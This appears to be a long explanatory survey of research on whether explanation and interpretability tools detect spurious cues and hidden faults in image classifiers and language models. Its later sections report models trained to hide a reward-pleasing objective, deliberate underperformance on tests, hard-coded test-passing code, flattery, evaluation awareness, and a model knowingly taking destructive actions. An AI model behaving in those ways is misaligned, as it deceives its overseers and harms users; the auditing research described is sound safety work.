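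The weighted mask is an easier test because it largely compares a method with itself, so a method that marked a few arbitrary specks of sky would score well if it marked the same specks with and without a bird. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of an image, had the highest score against the weighted mask (0.98) but scored only 0.075 against the ideal one. Still, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the ideal mask, so most reflected the background to a fair degree.

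The methods did badly at revealing wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in an ordinary set of bird and dog images. For each mislabelled image, they compared the heatmap from the resulting model with the heatmap from a model trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the heatmaps gave little sign of the error. This is unsurprising because a bird's outline affects the output whether the image is labelled "bird" or "dog". Influence functions are better suited to this fault because they use each training example's loss, which depends on its label.

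Some methods also failed to respond to reset weights. Adebayo's group took VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, and replaced its trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, deconvolution and several relatives of LRP hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. Leon Sixt and colleagues had proved why this happens. In these methods, the backward calculation comes close to multiplying by a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The signal from the upper layers then affects only the strength of the pattern that reaches the pixels. Such a heatmap cannot reveal that the upper layers are broken, and it is poor evidence about what a working network uses.

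Heatmaps for unfamiliar inputs could mislead a viewer. The researchers ran pictures of clothing through one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. With the plain gradient, the two networks' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001. Both sets of heatmaps probably showed the garment's outline, even though their pixel rankings were unrelated.

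### Tags, stripes and blur

The researchers in the bird experiment knew what to look for. In a 2022 study, which is also the source of the example of the engineer with the knee X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help users who don't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three cues in each collection: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the cue was paired with the "pre-puberty" class.

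To confirm that a model used the cue, they defined a spurious score:

score = P( f(x + cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is an image without the cue, f(x) is the class the model assigns to it, and j is the class paired with the cue in training. Suppose a model assigns 150 untagged X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If it classifies 135 of them as pre-puberty once the tag is pasted in, its score is 0.9.

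The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The comparison therefore leaves out models that rely on a cue only some of the time. The score is calculated by repeating a counterfactual edit over many images, so an engineer who already suspects the tag could compute the score to check her suspicion, without needing a heatmap.

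Three measures then compare heatmaps, again by structural similarity.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model's heatmap of an image with the cue, and a mask showing only the cue | The method finds the cue |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' heatmaps of an image without the cue | The method gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious models' heatmaps of an image with the cue | The sound model looks faulty |

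A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's heatmap with the mask. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

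The researchers' rule of thumb treats similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The known-signal values are therefore moderate to high, and the methods marked the tag when it was in the picture.

The cause-for-concern values do not fit the conclusion Adebayo's group drew from them, that the methods give no sign of an unknown cue. By the group's own definition, that conclusion requires high values, and only guided backpropagation has one. The other three methods score 0.35 to 0.39, so the spurious and normal models produced rather different heatmaps of the same untagged hands.

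An engineer can't necessarily use such a difference as a warning, because they have only one model and no normal version to compare it with. Two normal models trained with different random seeds might also have a similarity of 0.37, and then the value would not be evidence about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind but did not report how similar the normal ones were to each other. Without that baseline, the low values neither support nor refute their conclusion.

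The evidence of false alarms is stronger. The known-signal row and the last row both use the mask of the tag, but the model in the known-signal row depends on the tag and the model in the last row doesn't. The gradient's value is 0.65 for the first model and 0.56 for the second. On the dog photographs, the normal model has the higher value, 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the spurious model. A heatmap that marks the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

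Blur was harder to detect. On hand X-rays, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, even though the researchers knew where the blur was. The paper also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the failure is uncertain.

TCAV, the method that tests for a named concept, was better at avoiding false alarms. When the researchers gave it the tag or the stripes as a concept, a statistical test separated spurious models from normal ones, and the normal models did not appear to depend on the cue. TCAV failed to detect blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the cues. TCAV would therefore probably not have revealed the problem to an engineer who did not think to test for a tag.

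A related program, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping them. But the cutting step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

Influence functions had a different weakness. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too, which could alert an engineer who looked at them. But the share of top-ranked images from the correct class also rose, so someone who checked only that share would have found the faulty model more convincing than the sound one.

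The cause-for-concern measure covers only cues that are unknown because the engineer sees no image that contains them. A cue can also remain unknown because she sees it but doesn't recognise the problem. If half her knee X-rays have a tag, she will soon come across one, but she may not recognise that it is a problem. The same team studied whether people do in a separate experiment with 200 participants.

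### Differences that only software could find

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues supplied the missing baseline by replacing the person with a classifier. The classifier receives one explanation and decides whether it came from a spurious model or a normal one. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. Using percentages also makes it possible to compare heatmaps, influential examples and concepts fairly, whereas the 2022 measures use different units for each.

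For each planted cue (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Because the test models were not used in training, the classifier could not succeed by memorising the quirks of particular random seeds.

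In theory, the average loss of a well-trained classifier approaches 1 − JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits, between explanations of spurious models and explanations of normal ones. JS is 0 if the two sets of explanations are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

All three kinds of explanation scored above 50% for every cue. With integrated gradients, the classifier often identified spurious models with 100% accuracy on one of the two datasets. It did well even on pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where the researchers could see nothing suspicious in the heatmaps. This supports the idea that the low cause-for-concern values of 2022 at least partly reflected real differences between models.

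An engineer could not easily use this information, because the classifier learned from 140 models of the same task, half of which contained the fault it was meant to detect. She would have to know about the tag before she could build such a collection for the knee X-rays.

Feature-synthesis tools are meant to reveal a fault without needing an image that contains it. They construct a picture or patch that strongly pushes the model's output towards a chosen class. If a network has learned to treat a tag as a sign of arthritis, the constructed patch might look like lettering. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues tested such tools by planting 12 triggers in an image network, including small patches and changes of visual style. An attacker might plant similar triggers, but these stood in for faults that no test image would show. The researchers also tried 16 attribution methods, which often failed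 to identify the triggers even on images that contained them. They then compared seven synthesis tools by whether people could recognise the trigger from the pictures produced.

### Coughs in happy speech

Experimenters can plant a cue at a known time in a recording and check whether an explanation highlights that moment. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. A classifier's AUROC for happiness rose from 0.761 on the original recordings to 0.943 with the coughs, which shows that it had learned to use the cough as a shortcut.

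Their explanation method is a variant of LIME that silences random tenth-of-a-second pieces of a recording. Instead of a linear model, it uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the classifier's score from which pieces were silenced. The pieces that most improve the forest's predictions count as important. For the classifier trained with coughs, this ranking located the cough with an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a random piece of the cough ranked above a random piece of the rest of the recording 92% of the time.

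The study doesn't report how well the same method locates coughs when the classifier is trained on clean speech, which would be a useful comparison. In the one example shown, the clean classifier relied most on the word "great" but also gave the cough some importance. Bolaños and colleagues think this is reasonable, since a classifier trained on few coughs may react to one. Some of the 0.92 could therefore come from the cough being an unusual sound rather than from its planted link with happiness.

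The same study shows why it is worth testing explanation methods on tasks where the correct explanation is known. In a task of counting bass-drum hits, SHAP scored best on the common check of deleting the highest-ranked pieces of the input, but worst when its explanations were compared with the true positions of the hits.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues made the comparison that the cough experiment lacked, using images. They wanted to know whether heatmaps highlight a watermark because the model has learned something from it or because it stands out. They used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and a pale, translucent logo with lettering. They trained networks in three settings:

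- Confounded: 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark.
- Balanced: half of each had it.
- No watermark: none had it.

They trained 25 networks in each setting, using five random splits of the data and five random seeds. The table gives the average AUROC on each kind of test set.

| Trained on | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
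| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets, so they had no harmful shortcut. A heatmap method that detects shortcuts should distinguish the confounded networks from the balanced ones.

To measure this, the researchers divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image, ignoring whether each score was positive or negative. A ratio of 2 means that the watermark gets twice the average importance. These are the ratios for cat pictures with the watermark (those for dogs were slightly lower):

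| Trained on | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermark | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

In most cases, the watermark was assigned roughly twice the average importance, whatever the network had learned. The ratio was highest for networks trained without the watermark. On the same photographs with no watermark, the ratio for that area was close to 1. This is odd for the confounded networks, because the absence of a watermark is evidence of a cat.

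Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in these ratios each factor explained. Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training, which distinguishes the confounded setting from the balanced one, explained 2% to 3%. This second range covers only those two settings. Within them, presence explained 61% to 70%, so the contrast is slightly larger when both factors are compared on the same settings.

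An edge filter produced similar results without using any network. The filter sums a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel. In a flat area the result is 0. For a pixel of brightness 0.9 surrounded by 0.5, it is 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, which is a high value when the sign is ignored. The filter's ratio for watermarked cats was 1.79, within the range that most of the attribution methods gave. Salience, or how much something stands out in an image, is therefore a serious rival explanation when a heatmap highlights a tag.

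Image files normally store black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues swapped these values and retrained the networks, which helped to show what kind of salience mattered. The retrained networks performed almost exactly as before, but gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients changed in the same way in the confounded and balanced settings. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ continued to highlight the watermark, perhaps because they respond more to edges than to brightness.

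For integrated gradients, the zero baseline is a likely reason. With this baseline, the method gives no importance to pixels stored as 0, which are the white pixels after the swap. Two engineers with the same X-rays and equally good models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the hospital tag because their software stored white differently.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Most of the methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training. Only deconvolution behaved as a detector of shortcuts should, responding to the changes only when the network had learned from data in which lightness was a clue.

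### What a defender of heatmaps could answer

Clark's ratio ignores the signs of the pixel scores, which may have hidden the most useful difference between the networks. In a confounded network, the watermark should push the output towards "dog". In a balanced network, its pixels might push in both directions and largely cancel out. Suppose four watermark pixels each score +1 in the confounded network, but score +1, −1, +1 and −1 in the balanced one. The totals are 4 and 0, but the average size is 1 in both. A red-and-blue heatmap would show this difference, but Clark's ratio would not.

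The watermark's high importance could also be correct in all three settings. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test set, so the unfamiliar logo affected their output. The balanced networks may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to work out what lay underneath it. If so, the heatmaps correctly showed what affected the output but could not distinguish harmful dependence from harmless dependence.

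The experiment was also limited to one fairly small type of network, default settings and, for SHAP, an all-zero baseline. A baseline closer to an ordinary photograph might have reduced the effect of brightness. In the horse photographs that Lapuschkin's group studied, LRP highlighted the source tag for one classifier but mainly the horse and rider for another. The pictures were the same, so salience alone cannot explain the difference, although the two classifiers were of very different types.

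Clark and colleagues point out that the default settings often follow the recommendations of the methods' developers, and that their LRP settings match those of the earlier study. They also argue that anyone who saw a watermark with two or three times the average importance would think it mattered. They accept that what the network has learned somewhat affects the heatmaps. The gap between the confounded and balanced settings was small but statistically significant for every method. This agrees with Cardozo's result, because a classifier trained on many heatmaps can exploit a small, consistent difference that a person looking at one heatmap would miss.

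### Using explanations to correct the fault

Most of these experiments test whether an explanation reveals a fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also compares ways of correcting one. The comparison uses hard conditions that are common in medicine, with little data and a shortcut that holds for nearly every image, including the validation images developers use to choose settings.

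In tests, three correction methods based on explanations generally worked better than two that use none. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which software alters an image just enough to change the model's answer. A person who knows the task then judges whether the true answer has changed too.

One example uses portraits in which smiling people usually have a bolder watermark. The software changed the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by strengthening the watermark without changing the mouth. The judge would keep the label "not smiling", and the edited portrait would go into the training data, where it weakens the link between watermark and smile. The share of edits on which the judge and the model agree also measures progress. If they agree on 30 edits out of 100, the model's criteria for a smile are still badly wrong.

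This approach does not require anyone to suspect the watermark beforehand, which is a clear advantage over TCAV or a hand-made edit. It needs a generator that can produce realistic changes and someone to judge many pictures. In large experiments, an unbiased model can replace the human judge, but an engineer who already had such a model would not need to repair the biased one. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

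The other four methods require a list of which training images contain the cue. Since developers rarely have one, Delzer and Bender also tried to produce it with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy works well when the model relies on the cue for many images and on the object itself for many others. In a set of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, it separated the images the model recognised by colour from those the model recognised by shape. It worked poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the pattern. If only 5 of 1,000 images of arthritic knees lack the tag, the heatmaps for those 5 may not form a separate group.

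The same shortage makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If the validation set contains four arthritic knees without a tag, one extra correct answer raises the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. A developer who tries 20 settings and keeps the best may be choosing one that scored well by chance.

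## Experiments on text classifiers and language models

A misleading cue in text can be a single word, the length of a sentence or the way someone phrases a request. These cues rarely appear in the same place, so experimenters can't mask them the way they can mask a watermark on an image. But text is much easier to edit than an X-ray, and a language model can suggest and make the edits.

### Finding cues in text classifiers

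Natural language inference is a standard task for text classifiers. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that popular datasets for this task let models predict the answer from only one of the sentences. Negation is one cue that makes this possible. In MNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset, the word "never" multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 2.86.

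That figure describes the dataset but does not show whether a model trained on it uses the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents software that looks for such cues and then tests whether a model depends on them. A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes cues, writing each as a small program that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The software runs these programs on the training data and keeps the cues that correlate with a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.

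Next comes a screening test, which uses counter-examples: pairs that contain the cue but have a different correct label. A model that relies on "never" should wrongly call many of these pairs contradictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it does so for 60 of 200 counter-examples with the word, and for 20 of 200 comparable pairs without it. The rates are 0.3 and 0.1, and the rate for both groups together is 80/400 = 0.2. The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

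z = (0.3 − 0.1) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.2 / 0.04 = 5

If the word made no difference, z would exceed 1.64 only about 5% of the time. The model's z is well above 1.64, which is a reason to suspect that the word affects its results. That suspicion could be wrong, because sentences with "never" may differ from the others in another way, such as being longer or harder to understand.

The last stage therefore edits the text. One language model rewrites a pair to remove the cue without changing how the two sentences are related. The small program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model, from another developer, checks that the relation is the same. For example, the hypothesis "The museum never opens on Sundays" follows from the premise "The museum opens only on weekdays", and it still does if "never opens" is changed to "is closed". If the edit lowers the tested model's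 probability of "contradiction" from 0.6 to 0.2, the change Δp is −0.4. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model uses a cue if the average Δp over many edits is below −0.03 and statistically significant. When they audited 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

The search of MNLI produced ten cues, including negation, the length of the hypothesis and several measures of how many words the two sentences share. The edits confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them, and that RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor, used six. The three that only BERT used were cues for contradiction. The remaining cue combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither model depended on it, so an auditor who relied only on the statistics would have raised a false alarm.

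Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which cues each model exploits. Their experiment is therefore almost as informative as one with planted faults, and it tests faults that arose naturally.

They also checked classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive. The statistics again flagged ten cues in each of two datasets, but when they edited the reviews, they found no dependence on any of the 13 cues that were common enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because words of praise are what the task is about. But the test is fairly easy to pass. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, and a competent classifier will respond to that instead.

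Knowing the cues also helped repair the models. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT alongside a small model given only the cues, so that learning them did less to reduce BERT's training error. Its accuracy on HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading, rose from about 52% to 65%. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, six of the ten cues found were mentions of groups of people. They covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, but not "male" or "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by these cues raised accuracy for the worst combination of group and label from 59% to 72%. An earlier study that used the human annotations had reached 70%.

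UNMASK can find only cues that can be expressed as a short program, such as a word count, so it misses cues like political slant or a sarcastic tone. When several cues occur in the same text, the software usually removes them together, so Δp can exaggerate the effect of each one.

The first two stages need no model, and Ravuru and Srivastava also ran them on RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers that developers use to test reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers train language models to score higher. In the mathematics questions, a didactic opening sentence was associated with the preferred answers. If a reward model favored such openings, a language model trained on its scores might learn to sound like a teacher without getting better at mathematics.

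### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to please a flawed reward model and to hide that it was doing so. They then held an auditing game, in which teams of investigators tried to discover the trained behaviour without being told what it was. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

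Four teams are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. If each team had a 40% chance of success, at least three of the four would still succeed in about 18% of games. The same people cannot repeat a game, because they now know the answer. The difficulty also depends on the fault. In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and investigators who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify these models.

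Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, which has no memory of previous games. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely discloses. Some of these behaviours are faults that ordinary training could produce, such as flattery, made-up citations, and code that passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, look more like sabotage.

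There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and two from fictional documents describing a model that does. In each pair, one model reveals less about the behaviour than the other when questioned.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on every model. These are some of the overall results:

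| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with nothing to indicate a conversation. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them.

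User sampling, in which a model writes the user's side of the conversation, exposed a model that gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Chatting rarely reveals this behaviour, because an investigator would have to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. User sampling produced users who said they worked there. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

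The best tool's advantage depended a lot on how the models had learned their behaviours. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because such models tend to produce similar text when asked to continue a passage. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared on those that revealed less. Developers who accidentally train a fault into a model rarely do so with thousands of documents describing it, so the 58% figure is probably too high for ordinary failures.

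### What tools that read internals added

Five of the tools read or change the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders list the active features, activation oracles give written answers to questions about the activity, and the logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activity would predict. The other two are steering tools, which add a chosen direction to the activity to make the model more forthcoming.

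On the model in each pair that revealed more, these five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model was trained on documents, but made almost no difference if it was trained on conversations. On the models that revealed less, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each outperforming chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

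The most favourable example for sparse autoencoders is a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a list of active features, which included AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the gain could be smaller on a model they hadn't worked with.

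Tools often produced relevant evidence without helping the agent succeed, partly because the agent didn't use them much. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as when it had only chat. In half of those runs, its questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the hidden behaviour. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

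The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. On the model that wrote expected answers into its code, a sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this strong clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked whether the code worked on new inputs. It made the same kind of mistake with evidence from outside the model. A summary described a model that became more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the agent attributed this to flattery.

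A more capable investigator might do better, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. But the scoring is generous, since the agent can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, and a real team would have to investigate each of them before a release. Every model in AuditBench also has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

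### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that ordinary models already showed. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. To find the cause, it then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each version.

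In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code. The code contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds the result down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the random part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of doing the arithmetic. The names are a spurious feature that works in most everyday code, because parameters called "max" and "min" usually are a maximum and a minimum. The shortcut fails when a programmer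 chooses misleading names.

Other cases had less obvious causes. One model responded to a request for a light-hearted comedy with a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy. Another model invented a file name when the prompt included an instruction to add no other text to the answer. Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing.

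Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test explanation methods. Each test item consists of a behaviour, an edit, and the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discarded items with changes in between. For example, renaming the parameters lowered the error rate from 87% to 3%, so they counted the claim about that edit as true.

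The gap between the thresholds helps avoid mistaking chance variation for a real effect. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after it, the measured difference would still have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A change of 25 points could therefore easily be due to chance, while a change of 50 points is almost certainly real.

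Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It saw only the conversation in one condition, and in three others it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in prose. None of the three improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all the settings the researchers tried, and none was distinguishable from zero.

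The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

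The tools' output almost always included both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. Among the claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. Opus had to infer the connection from the two appearing near each other, which it could already do by reading the conversation. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, and sometimes misled Opus, and the two effects cancelled out.

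Karvonen and colleagues also asked the model itself to predict how edits would change its behaviour. After training on thousands of these experiments, Qwen3-8B made much better predictions than before, and did about as well as Opus. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B did equally well. The improvement therefore came from learning how Qwen3-8B tends to behave, and there was no sign that it had special access to its own workings. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text gave mixed results. On new cases, the explanations misled capable readers by suggesting specific edits that often did not work.

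### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games than in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behaviour leaves traces that don't belong in the conversation. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an investigator can list the concepts active inside it and look for one that nobody has mentioned. In the randomNum case, the cause is the pair of names in the code, which anyone reading the conversation can see, so there is no out-of-place concept to find.

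The way researchers plant a behaviour may make the traces stronger. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, analyse what happens when developers fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further, on a dataset whose examples all share some incidental property. Each example i pushes the model's weights by an amount

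gᵢ = αᵢA + tᵢ

where A is a direction common to all the examples, αᵢ is how strongly example i pushes in that direction, and tᵢ is what the example teaches about the task. The αᵢA terms all add up, while the task terms are spread over many directions. Suppose there are 1,000 examples on 100 subjects, and each pushes one unit towards the shared property and one unit towards its own subject. After training, the total push is 1,000 units for the shared property and only 10 for each subject. The largest component of the change in the weights, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds, is then almost entirely the shared property.

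Developers can also introduce faults by accident. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found the direction responsible without any labels, then repeated the training while blocking changes along it. In a coding model with 32 billion weights, the harmful answers disappeared and the model kept 98% of its gain on the task. In another experiment, fine-tuning a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts shifted its answers on other political subjects to the right, and the method more than halved this shift.

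The calculation produces an unlabeled direction, so someone still has to work out what it represents and whether it is a fault. It also requires the shared property to dominate the change in weights. Gemma's tendency to rely on parameter names probably came from a large and varied body of code, with no single batch of training in which it dominated that change.

The contrast between the two kinds of experiment is smaller than it appears. Tools that read internals gave uneven gains even in AuditBench. The tasks also differed, since an agent in AuditBench had to discover an unknown behaviour, while the predictor in CHIVE was given the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause. A tool could help with the first task but not the second. CHIVE also covers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses, and its filters favour those with a clear cause. Its data would therefore exclude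 a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, which may be the kind that ordinary testing misses.

### Why not just run the edit?

An engineer can test whether the parameter names cause Gemma's mistake by renaming them and looking at the new responses. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the result of an edit has no practical use when anyone can make the edit. They defend their test as a stand-in for harder cases where no clean edit exists. There is less reason to trust a tool on questions nobody can check if it can't help with questions whose answers are known.

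The objection seems right for faults triggered by something in the input. A full investigation with CHIVE measured the effect directly and cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, so an engineer who has the resources to read a sparse autoencoder's output could also run one.

A tool could still be useful by suggesting which edit to try. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommended natural-language autoencoders for this purpose, and the best-known success of these autoencoders was finding the training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described the problem those examples caused, and three others from the same work, to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For every problem, the cause the tool had revealed was among the first three guesses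 in at least 60% of attempts.

This comparison somewhat favours guessing, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have included the most revealing details. It also starts from a behaviour that someone has noticed. Guessing is impossible until then, but a tool that scans many conversations for strange internal activity could still find something new.

### Findings from audits before release

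Some questions about a model can't be answered by a simple edit to its input. For example, making a safety test more realistic changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell whether the model behaved well because it had recognised the test. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model sometimes took a situation to be an evaluation without saying so, and they used other methods to look for supporting evidence. If they are right, some of the model's good results may not carry over to real use.

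Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published with the models in June, reports a similar finding. Analyses of internal activity indicated that when the model took reckless or destructive actions, it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. This could affect how developers fix the problem, because a model that doesn't recognise an action as harmful may need better examples of harm, while one that recognises the harm and continues may need training that stops rewarding the result.

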